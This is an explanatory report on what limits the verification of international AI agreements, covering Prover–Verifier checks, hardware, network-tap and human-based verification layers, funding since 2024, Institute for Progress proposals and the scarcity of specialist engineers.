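# What limits AI verification: research money, specialist talent or political demand

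## What AI verification needs, and what it means for something to limit it

AI verification means outsiders checking that a state or company follows agreed rules on training and using artificial intelligence (AI), without relying on its word. The rules might cap the size of a training run, require safety tests before a release, or forbid certain kinds of data. They could come from a treaty, a national law or a deal between companies. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors and satellites have checked declarations about missiles and nuclear material for decades. AI has no comparable system yet. Researchers have built and tested few of the tools, and no agreement between rival states requires them. People in the field disagree about why. Some blame a shortage of research money, others a shortage of specialists, and others a lack of governments willing to require checks or submit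 to them.

A government that worries about advanced AI may still refuse to hold back alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list reasons why states might want a deal: an AI arms race would be expensive and could end in war, dangerous capabilities could reach terrorists, and trade in AI services would benefit from common rules. They compare the obstacle to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each gains by racing while the other holds back, so both race. Restraint can last if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly, can retaliate, and can see what the other did, but verification provides only the last of these conditions.

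States have not always insisted on verification. According to Harack and colleagues, governments refused to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union later developed biological weapons in secret, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that defectors, not the convention, exposed the programme.

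For AI, the pressure is recent. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that ordinary legal threats might be enough to enforce such a slowdown at home. Holding a foreign rival to the same terms is harder.

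### Prover and Verifier

In computer science, the Prover is the party that must show it complies, and the Verifier is the party that checks. Suppose State A (the Prover) promises State B (the Verifier) not to train any AI model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic chips perform). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with such limits and finds that their outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand H100s would reach State A's limit in about four weeks, and one thousand would reach it in under ten months.

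State A, the Prover, declares its large data centres and the work each one did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the Verifier's job into four checks. Applied to the example, State B must establish that:

- the declared training runs happened as State A described them;
- those runs obeyed the rule, here by staying under 10^25 FLOP;
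- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- State A has no large data centres missing from its declaration.

A state that cheats will choose the method its inspectors are least likely to detect, so the regime is about as good as its worst check. If three of the four checks would each catch a violation 95 times in 100 and the fourth only 20 times, State A's risk of exposure is around 20 per cent. The search for hidden sites may well be the weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. The image classifier behind that estimate caught every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. State A could break its promise within a year using a thousand chips, which would draw far less than 10 megawatts.

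State A also has secrets to protect. Its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data are valuable, and State B has an obvious motive to steal them. Much of the engineering therefore goes into letting State B learn whether State A followed the rule and very little else.

### Three families of approach

Cryptographic proofs and recomputation test the declared work itself. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, so State A could in principle prove that a run stayed under the limit without showing the model. IFP lists faster proofs of AI workloads among the problems it would offer a prize for solving. Recomputation is a cruder method in which State A hands over cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix its data and intermediate results without disclosing them. State B later picks segments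 of the run at random, re-runs them on chips that both sides trust, and compares the results. If State A had faked one segment in a hundred, 300 random picks would catch at least one fake with a probability of about 95 per cent, assuming that a fake fails the comparison. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover might be able to construct results that pass without having done the work, so recomputation needs further tests against spoofing.

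Hardware inside AI chips or beside them can do some of the checking. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are changes to the chips, or to the software running on them, that help verify how or where an owner uses them. Recent Nvidia chips already include one, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on each other's private data and see only the result. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state, and note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of verification methods (2026) also covers location verification, in which a chip exchanges signals with several servers and the delays show roughly where it is. Other devices sit next to the chips. A network tap copies or fingerprints data-centre traffic. *Fingerprinting All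 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the Verifier fingerprints and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the data centre, and the Prover must later show that its declared work matches the record. Power meters give a rougher measure of how hard the chips worked, and secure enclosures detect or resist physical tampering. Harack and colleagues think that a focused effort might deploy such external devices in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock.

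Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services need much less new technology. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and MIRI judges that they could start almost immediately if the host lets them in. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews rely on the fact that large projects need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. National technical means, such as satellites and espionage, work without the other side's permission. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work against a government that vets and watches a small team, and teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

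### The six layers

Baker and colleagues arranged these methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could perform all four checks on its own, with the other layers as backup.

| Layer | How it would expose a false declaration | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Poor security record; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
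| Network taps | Vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
| Analog sensors, with recomputation | Power readings estimate total work; re-runs test whether the declaration accounts for it | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computing clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
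| Interviews of personnel | Staff contradict one another or the declaration | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, signals and cyber intelligence | Third parties can hardly check the findings |

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the design. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they could sketch a plausible answer to every obstacle they had identified. They also say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that a capable state could get around the three technical layers until research advances. So in mid-2025, a government could have quickly deployed only three of the six proposed layers, the human ones, and nobody could estimate their reliability with much confidence. A year later, IFP found that most of the promising technologies were still not working prototypes.

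### What "binding constraint" means

AI verification is a young field where money, talent and political demand are all scarce, so scarcity alone doesn't show which of them limits progress. Political demand here means a government's willingness to require, pay for or submit to verification. An input is the binding constraint if more of it would speed progress with the other two unchanged, while more of the other two would have no effect without it. The answer holds only for present quantities, because if money is the constraint now, something else will be once there is enough of it.

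Whether any input binds in this sense depends on how the inputs combine. Complements are useful only together, like bolts and nuts. With two of them, progress is the smaller of the two amounts, each suitably scaled:

progress = min(M / m, T / t)

where m is the money and t the number of engineers that one unit of progress requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prototype takes $2 million and five engineers for a year, and that the world has 20 suitable engineers.

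| Annual budget | Prototypes the money allows | Prototypes the engineers allow | Prototypes built |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| $40 million | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| $6 million | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| $12 million | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling the budget from $20 million changes nothing, because there are too few engineers. Doubling it from $6 million yields one more prototype, but only the first $2 million of new money is needed for that prototype, and the other $4 million goes unused. The marginal value of funding (the good done by the next dollar, as distinct from the average per dollar so far) can therefore drop to zero suddenly.

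When inputs are substitutes, more of one can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that employers could hire engineers from neighbouring fields for an extra $400,000 each. Every prototype beyond the fourth would then cost $4 million instead of $2 million, so a budget of $20 million would produce seven prototypes and $40 million would produce twelve. Specialists would be as scarce as before, but more money would still produce more prototypes. How realistic this is depends on how quickly outsiders become useful. Baker and colleagues think that experience in computer security research transfers best, though several of the security experts they interviewed said that AI verification involves different threats from those they usually plan for, since the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all be colluding against the Verifier.

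Political demand can stand in for engineering too. A government that allows foreign inspectors to live in its data centres needs fewer sophisticated devices than one that admits nobody. According to IFP, a reliable international deal struck today would probably have to rest on intrusive measures such as mass inspections or shutting data centres down. Engineering can also make up for weak political demand, since tools that protect secrets make a deal easier to accept. Arguments about what limits the field are therefore often about how far one input can replace another, even when the people arguing discuss only which is scarcest.

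Finding the binding constraint does not settle where to spend money. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute limit falls, the search for hidden data centres will fail before the other parts of a verification regime. But they decline to recommend concentrating research there, because progress may be harder to make.

### A prototype, a tested system and a system in use

"Progress" has so far meant prototypes, but people who discuss AI verification often conflate three outcomes. A working prototype shows that a method can work when nobody is trying to defeat it. A tested system has withstood specialists' attempts to defeat it and could be manufactured and installed. A system in use operates under an agreement, with a Prover who has accepted it and a Verifier who acts on the results.

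Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes work towards the first two. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded red team (specialists hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The systems already in use are outside AI, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections and the US-Russian START treaties. Political demand for such systems can lapse. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted on-site inspections under the treaties in August 2022, for reasons unrelated to faulty instruments.

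A different shortage can limit each outcome. Prototypes often lack equipment. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck and estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, a gap that money or donated chips could fill. Testing needs attackers as good as a hostile state's, and people with those skills mostly have other jobs. Baker and colleagues advise building pilots first, then bringing in world-class red teams, and manufacturing last, to avoid wasting the time of organisations that have little to spare. Use under an agreement needs consent and large-scale production, up to one device for every data-centre chip if the Verifier wants small margins of error. It is hard to see who would order millions of devices that no law or treaty required.

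The stages are not fully separate. Amodo's engineers want companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim, so weak demand can slow work even at the prototype stage. Some methods may also be impossible, in which case money, talent and demand are not what limits them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

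That leaves research money, specialist talent and political demand as possible limits on AI verification. These explanations compete only if they concern the same method at the same stage. For example, a network-tap prototype could lack money while the red team that should attack it lacks people, and a whistleblower programme, which needs hardly any engineering, could lack a government willing to set it up.

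## The view that money is the limit: who has funded AI verification since 2023

One explanation for the lack of AI verification tools is that hardly anyone has paid for them. On this view, enough engineers know roughly what to build, but they lack salaries, chips and spare machines on which to test attacks. Companies have little reason to pay and governments have committed little, so the work depends on a few donors. If this view is right, another grant should produce another prototype fairly soon.

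How plausible this view is depends partly on how much money there has been. The public figures are hard to compare because they may show the budget a funder announced, the grants it awarded, or what the recipients spent. Most of the figures for AI verification are for announced budgets and awarded grants.

### The grants and budgets so far

In 2024, three donors held a funding round for FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design in which a secure processor sealed in with an AI chip checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules. They expected to give $1–4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). They wanted compelling prototypes within 12 months, starting from technology that was mostly concepts and laboratory tests. They also offered extra awards to teams that finished early,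 which the fund called "trading money for speed".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million in grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit) $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. About three quarters of the money went to three companies: Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects), Amodo ($1.23 million) and TamperSec ($461,000). Most of the rest went to universities, led by the University of Southern California with $512,000. The fund warned that some grants might fall through, so the amount spent may be lower. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also lists the round. Separately, Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, records $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 to the company Saturn Data for FlexHEG prototypes.

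Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, issued a broader call in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million for prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, red teams, workshops and a new research organisation. Longview preferred mechanisms that could work on existing chips over those that needed a new chip design. It later wrote that it had directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its causes and had helped "catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. That summary gives no figure for the hardware grants. Longview presumably awarded some money, but the total may not have fallen within the planned range.

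Private investors have since put in more money than the FlexHEG donors did. Lucid Computing, the start-up with the H100 testbed, had 15 staff and closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

Some larger budgets are only partly for verification. In 2025, Tallinn supported three groups whose verification studies the previous section described. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.02 million for a RAND centre on technology and security policy, $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $1.61 million for MIRI, which would get most of its share only if other donors matched it. The grants were for general support, and all three groups do a great deal of work besides verification.

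The US government's spending on verification is even harder to isolate. Its main AI testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the same figures. CAISI spends much of its effort on evaluating AI models, so only part of the $10 million can have gone to verification.

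| Date | Source of money | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute and Borgeson | $4.1 million | FlexHEG research | Awarded, some grants perhaps not paid |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $0.5 million | FlexHEG prototypes at Saturn Data | Awarded |
| 2025 | Donors advised by Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million | Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Announced, total awards unclear |
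| 2025 | Tallinn | $2.9 million | General support for RAND's centre, Oxford Martin and MIRI | Awarded, partly conditional; only partly for verification |
| Fiscal 2026 | US Congress | Up to $10 million | CAISI | Appropriated; only partly for verification |
| November 2026 | Private investors | $13 million | Lucid Computing | Raised |

Awards dedicated to verification total $4.6 million. If Longview gave out what it planned, donors have provided $6.6–14.6 million, and money from Lucid's investors brings the total to about $20–28 million. Including the partly relevant budgets in full would raise it to $33–41 million, which is certainly too high because only part of each budget is relevant.

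The true total could still be higher, because these sums leave out several possible funders, including the foundations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, Britain's research agency ARIA and its AI Security Institute, other US agencies, the European Union and China. AI and chip companies may also pay for relevant work internally. A rough calculation from the size of the workforce also suggests a higher total. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification worldwide, "by some optimistic measures". Assuming each costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the field spends about $12.5 million a year on people alone. Dedicated grants of $6.6–14.6 million over three years would not cover that, so much of the workforce must be funded from other budgets.

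### Why money might be the limit

Equipment costs are the most concrete part of the argument. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, according to IFP. The entire FlexHEG round could have bought one rack, with about $1 million left for engineers. Amodo's grant would have paid for less than half a rack. Red teams add to the cost because they need machines they are free to damage, and they can learn little from a device that protects one server about how a whole cluster could leak or be used to cheat.

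Salaries would also use up the available money quickly. Longview Philanthropy considered giving $2–10 million to found a research organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs in two to three years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 7 to 33 person-years of work, with nothing left for chips. Longview expected the design to take "many person-years" to build and secure. An initial grant at the lower end would mostly have paid for recruiting a team and writing a plan.

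Supporters of this view can also point to how little work had gone into specific problems by early 2025. The open questions in Longview Philanthropy's call were basic. A prototype existed for checking a chip's location, but it relied on the server's ordinary processor, which a dishonest owner controls, and it still needed testing for resistance to the theft of cryptographic keys. Several researchers had described chips that slow down unless they receive a valid licence, but Longview was still asking whether this could work on leading Nvidia chips. It thought existing security standards were a starting point for tamper-resistant enclosures, but that protecting AI chips would take new research. When few people have tried a problem, researchers often learn a lot from the first few attempts, so the next million dollars could be worth more than the average million in a crowded field.

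Security companies normally recover their research costs from customers, but no ordinary customer needs all the protection that AI verification requires. Verification has to work even if the owner of the chips is trying to cheat, possibly with help from the chip designer, manufacturer and cloud provider. Many customers do want secure AI hardware, and Longview Philanthropy noted that AI companies were hiring hardware security staff, partly to stop thieves from stealing model weights. But a company guarding its weights owns the chips and wants the security to work.

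The call divided potential cheats into three types, following earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. Typical companies don't look for ways to break the rules, and Longview thought a Verifier could check them without special hardware. Openly hostile states can probably defeat any device they physically control. Hardware helps most against covert cheats, who would break the rules if they were confident they wouldn't be caught. A commercial market mostly involves typical companies, for whom weak protection is good enough, so it might never produce the stronger protection that rival states need. IFP similarly considers the field as a whole too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

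Lucid's $13 million is a partial counterexample. Its product provides hardware-backed evidence of where an AI model ran, which could matter to a customer whose contract promises that data will stay in the European Union. Some of the engineering should carry over to verification between states, but the customer's problem is much easier because the customer distrusts a supplier and can usually trust the chip maker. Nexithon Technologies also presents the investment as a bet that regulators will demand such proof. If they don't, it is unclear how many buyers will pay for it, so even the private money in this field may depend on political demand.

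### The Institute for Progress proposals

In August 2026, IFP published the most detailed public list of what more money could buy. Five of its recommendations directly concern verification research, and a sixth would expand CAISI, which would lead much of the work.

IFP would begin with an AI Verification Consortium of AI companies, donors and the US government, with CAISI as a co-leader. The consortium would decide which claims its members want to verify and by when, make grants, and track whether each technology is likely to be ready in time. IFP says no organisation is now responsible for ensuring that the tools could be deployed if governments suddenly wanted them. Donors could set up the consortium alone, but IFP prefers to include the government because rival companies may not cooperate without its leadership, and because officials know which checks an international agreement would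 need. IFP concedes that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the results less, but it gives priority to a quick start. It gives no budget for the consortium.

Shared hardware testbeds would address the equipment shortage. The consortium would ask AI companies and large cloud providers to donate machines, agree on specifications, and give research teams direct access. These teams could build components, tamper with them and break them. The companies that IFP wants to involve already own large numbers of AI chips, so donating some would be a small sacrifice. Filling this gap might therefore take persuasion more than money, although donated machines still need space, electricity and staff.

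The simpler of the two kinds of prize would pay whoever solves a clearly specified problem, such as working out what a data centre was doing from its power and temperature readings, even when the operator tries to disguise it. IFP's model is ZPrize, a set of industry-funded competitions that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and in one category the gain reached 150 times. Donors pay only for success, but competitors must cover their own salaries and chips in the meantime, so announcing a prize would not get hardware to a team that lacks it.

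The more ambitious version is an "adversarial grand challenge". Each team would get a research budget and a small cluster, drawing perhaps less than one megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, such as one that allows running existing models but not training new ones, and install verification devices on one another's machines. They would then compete to break an agreement without being caught or to prove that another team had broken it. IFP does not expect such a contest to match the attacks of a top intelligence service, but it would give designers a determined opponent much earlier than they would otherwise have one. Lucid and others are developing the idea.

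The fourth proposal is for a fully verifiable data centre. Components that work separately may still interfere with one another, slow the chips down or cost too much when combined. A pilot would show whether a complete system can run advanced AI at a reasonable price, and IFP expects that it would take several attempts. IFP gives no price for this facility, but it cites a RAND estimate that a data centre built to protect model weights from theft would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. The two designs differ, since some verification devices give attackers new ways in, but their costs may be similar.

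IFP also wants research programmes at two US agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would pay for end-to-end prototypes, much as its predecessor did for nuclear test monitoring under Project Vela. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay for the underlying science, possibly through its X-Labs initiative, which supports organisations working on problems too large for a university laboratory. The NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion to X-Labs over ten years, so a verification laboratory would not need a new vote in Congress. One per cent of that budget, $15 million, would slightly exceed the highest estimate of total dedicated donations since 2024.

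The sixth recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, enough for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50–100 million. CAISI would lead the verification work, place staff inside AI companies, and pay those companies to adopt security and verification tools. At IFP's ratio of budget to staff, CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 would support about 22 people.

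Congress has made some progress towards a larger budget. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman supported an increase but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte and another member also drafted a broader AI bill with $100 million a year for CAISI. That draft will probably not advance, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, because of opposition among House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders.

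An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must then appropriate the money each year. By late 2026 it had not settled the amounts for fiscal 2027. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026) describes continuing negotiations and a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December.

CAISI has some of the money that IFP requested, and X-Labs has money it could use for verification. Lucid's testbed partly serves as a shared one. It is unclear whether anyone has committed funds to the consortium, the prizes, the verifiable data centre or a DARPA programme. The full list would cost far more than donors have given. If the "tens of millions" in IFP's estimate for an ideal prototyping cluster means $20–50 million, the prizes match ZPrize at $4 million, and the pilot data centre costs as much as RAND's smaller one, these three items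 alone would cost $61–104 million. That is 4 to 16 times the dedicated donations so far.

### Did funders run out of money or of projects?

A gap between a plan's cost and what donors have given doesn't prove that money is the limit, because almost any ambitious plan costs more than its authors have. Better evidence would be a funder that turned away good teams because its budget had run out.

The FlexHEG round offers some evidence that money is the limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund slightly exceeded the top of its $1–4 million estimate, so it evidently found enough acceptable projects to use the money. The Future of Life Institute's five contributions total exactly $1,000,000, Borgeson's nine total exactly $400,000, and Tallinn's total $2,699,000. These look like fixed budgets that the donors used up. If so, a larger budget would have meant larger grants or more of them.

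But the donors may have chosen those round sums after seeing the applications. The fund asks its advisers how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and lets the donors adjust the final amounts. They could have stopped at $4.1 million because the next dollar seemed more useful elsewhere. It is also not unusual for this fund to exceed an estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $10–20 million across many causes in its much larger 2025 round, and recommended $34.3 million. An excess of $0.1 million is therefore weak evidence about the number of good FlexHEG proposals.

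Other details suggest that good projects were scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund extended its deadline and was willing to consider late applications. Two companies, Earendil and Amodo, received 63 per cent of the money. The offer to pay more for faster work also makes most sense for donors who are shorter of time than money. None of this is conclusive, since funders extend deadlines for many reasons and the number of applications to the round isn't public.

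Longview Philanthropy went further in looking for projects. It told applicants that they did not need a developed plan, and offered to help strong candidates write one and find collaborators. It also sought founders with industry experience in secure hardware for its proposed research organisation. A funder with many finished proposals would have little need to do this. Longview's planned funding range of $2 million to $10 million also suggests that it did not know how much good work it would find.

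The results of the first round are also ambiguous. Its donors expected to make awards by December 2024 and wanted prototypes within a year of the awards. In August 2026, IFP found that most promising verification technologies, of which FlexHEGs are only one, had still not become working prototypes. This may be because $4.1 million was never enough, or because there were too few specialists and the existing teams could not have done more.

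The donors also had much more money than they spent on this field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was more than eight times the size of the FlexHEG round. The top of Longview's planned range would have been only a fifth of the money it directed that year. Transformer reported that the OpenAI Foundation announced over $130 million in 2026 for pandemic preparedness, cybersecurity, safer models and the effects of AI on young people. Verification was not one of the four areas, though some of it might count as work on safer models. IFP accepts that a new wave of American philanthropy could fill the gap, and in that case it would prefer the NSF to spend its limited funds on something else. So the budget for AI verification is small mainly because people with money have chosen to spend it on other things. They may have underrated the field, found too few teams to back, or doubted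 that any government would use the results.

In fiscal 2026, CAISI's maximum funding was about half a per cent of NIST's appropriation, and Congress could have increased it without straining the federal budget. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because he was unsure of the amount and the committee wanted to protect the bill. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI may hire. This kind of shortage in public funding is largely a lack of political demand, which here includes willingness to pay for verification. Counting it as evidence that money is the limit would count the same cause twice.

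The argument that money is the limit is strongest for teams that already exist and are waiting for machines. Amodo and the university groups could use another rack without finding founders or waiting for a treaty, and chips donated by a large AI company would help them as much as cash. The argument is weaker for new organisations, because Longview had millions of dollars to offer and was still looking for people to start one. The most useful missing figure is how many applicants Longview considered good enough to fund in 2025 but turned away only because the money had run out. If there were many, a donor could start by funding them.

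## The view that specialist talent is the limit

On this view, AI verification needs engineers with unusual skills. Most of them already have good jobs, and new ones take years to train, so another grant would mostly raise the pay of people already in the field. This shortage would explain why Longview Philanthropy had millions of dollars to offer and was still looking for founders.

### A field of about fifty people

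Even Naci Cankaya, who is actively recruiting for AI verification, names other limits besides talent. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on one of the field's first gatherings, a two-day workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, held at the initiative of the Future of Life Institute some time between early 2025 and April 2026. It calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding" and also mentions a shortage of "coordination capacity". A later draft by Cankaya, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also blames the lack of a shared vision, partly because clear goals make it easier to hire and raise money.

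A larger workshop, organised by the nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, followed on 17 May 2026 in San Francisco, alongside a major computer security conference. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended. If IFP is right that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification, at least half of those attending mainly did something else. The programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), lists 11 speakers, seven of them from universities. The others worked for Anthropic, RAND, the funder Coefficient Giving and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. No speaker came from a chip maker or a large cloud provider, although those companies employ many of the engineers the field needs.

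The research teams are small and overlap. Cankaya was one of five people who wrote *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Mauricio Baker was the lead author of RAND's study of the six layers, contributed to Cankaya's work on network taps, commented on the system overview and presented a proposal in San Francisco. The field is so small that a line of research could end if one person resigned, or begin with one good hire.

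### What the specialists would do

Hardware security engineers would design the devices and try to break them. Baker and colleagues want openly published chip designs for secure boot, in which a chip checks its software before running it, for Confidential Computing and for on-chip tamper-proofing. They list tamper-proof server enclosures as a separate task. They also want a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design files, so that a Verifier could find circuits a manufacturer had secretly added.

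Network taps need engineers who work with optical fibre and FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In one design, a splitter diverts some of the light from a fibre to an FPGA, which does the fingerprinting. According to Cankaya's *Research Note*, a study of such taps last updated in April 2026, similar devices already work in automated stock trading, including at the German stock exchange, and can handle 800 gigabits a second. Engineers would have to find out whether the split leaves enough light for the data centre's own equipment to work. They would also need another method for copper cables, which a passive splitter cannot tap, and a way to stop a Prover from hiding messages in the timing of data packets.

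Applied cryptographers would make zero-knowledge proofs faster and design the Prover's commitments. They would have to work closely with machine-learning engineers, because AI chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. An honest Prover's work may therefore fail a test that simply reruns the computation. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with this problem for the outputs of a trained model.

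Experts in formal verification write mathematical proofs that a program or circuit meets its specification, and a computer checks each step. They could, for example, prove that the logic of a network tap sends out only fingerprints. Such a proof would help persuade a Prover to let the tap into its data centre, though the Prover would still want to know that the physical device matched the proved design.

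Treaty practitioners know how rival governments handle access and disputes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a case where this matters. A fingerprint might not match the Prover's records because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit of memory. The parties need to agree in advance on a procedure for demanding more evidence until they know the cause. The agreement will collapse if they treat every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let cheats pass off violations as faults. Arms control has more people with this experience than AI verification does. Uppsala University (2026) held a two-day event in April for about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students. The university cites the American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched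 every truck that left. Few treaty practitioners are likely to know how an AI data centre works.

### Evidence of scarcity

A field of 50 people is too small for wage statistics, and national surveys rarely separate hardware security engineers or applied cryptographers from larger occupations. The available figures for 2026 cover wider labour markets, mainly the chip and data-centre industries.

The most quoted figure is a shortage of up to 157,000 workers in the US chip industry by 2030. Morales (2026), in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*, reports that only 3 per cent of US engineering graduates go into chipmaking, despite six-figure salaries. Hsiao (2026), in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays*, adds that the shortage could slow the construction of new plants and raise their costs. But the figure is a projection, not a count of vacancies. Kahl (2026), in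 *Experience Required*, explains that the consultancy McKinsey and two industry bodies estimated a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000 from planned factory capacity and assumptions about the supply of workers.

Hale (2026), in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, reports that half of the advertised data centre technician jobs had been open for more than a month. Globes' *Hardware engineer shortage a national issue* (2026) describes workers in Israel, a centre of chip design, leaving Intel for Nvidia, and a shortage that is holding back the country's technology industry.

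This is fairly weak evidence about AI verification. Most of the missing chip workers would work in factories, and data-centre technicians usually can't break a secure enclosure. Still, the figures suggest that experienced hardware engineers have plenty of other job offers.

AI companies compete for some of the same people. Fifteen people wrote an Anthropic study of software proofs in October 2026, as many as work at Lucid Computing. Blockchain companies want cryptographers because many of their products use zero-knowledge proofs, and some also want secure hardware. Quintus Kilbourn of the blockchain company Flashbots, for example, spoke in San Francisco about open hardware that outsiders could inspect. AI and blockchain companies also sometimes pay for research relevant to AI verification, which offsets part of the loss. Anthropic has promised a prototype of "provable inference", which would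 show that a particular set of model weights produced an output.

Security clearances probably narrow the pool of specialists further. Many of the people who know how intelligence services attack hardware learned it while working for one, and they can't freely publish or discuss what they know. New recruits to classified work may wait months for a clearance, and the US generally grants clearances only to citizens. A clearance can also make a specialist less useful in an international system, because a rival government may refuse to admit someone with close ties to American intelligence.

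The scarcest group may be Chinese specialists who work on verifying treaties. Participants at the Berkeley workshop concluded that mainland China has a small but growing AI safety community, but that a treaty-oriented AI verification community there is "essentially nonexistent". China has many chip engineers and cryptographers, but few of them seem to work on this problem. American engineers couldn't do the work for both countries, because Cankaya's design assumes that neither side can trust advanced chips made by the other. Each government would therefore need people able to build or check its own equipment. That increases the number of specialists an agreement would need, and American donors can do little to increase the number in China.

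### Would more money bring in more people?

Talent would limit progress even with generous funding if four things were true:

- the next stage of work needs people with rare combinations of skills;
- those people will not move for any salary that funders could realistically offer;
- newcomers take too long to become useful;
- nothing else can do the specialists' work.

If any of these is false, money can get around the shortage, at least in part.

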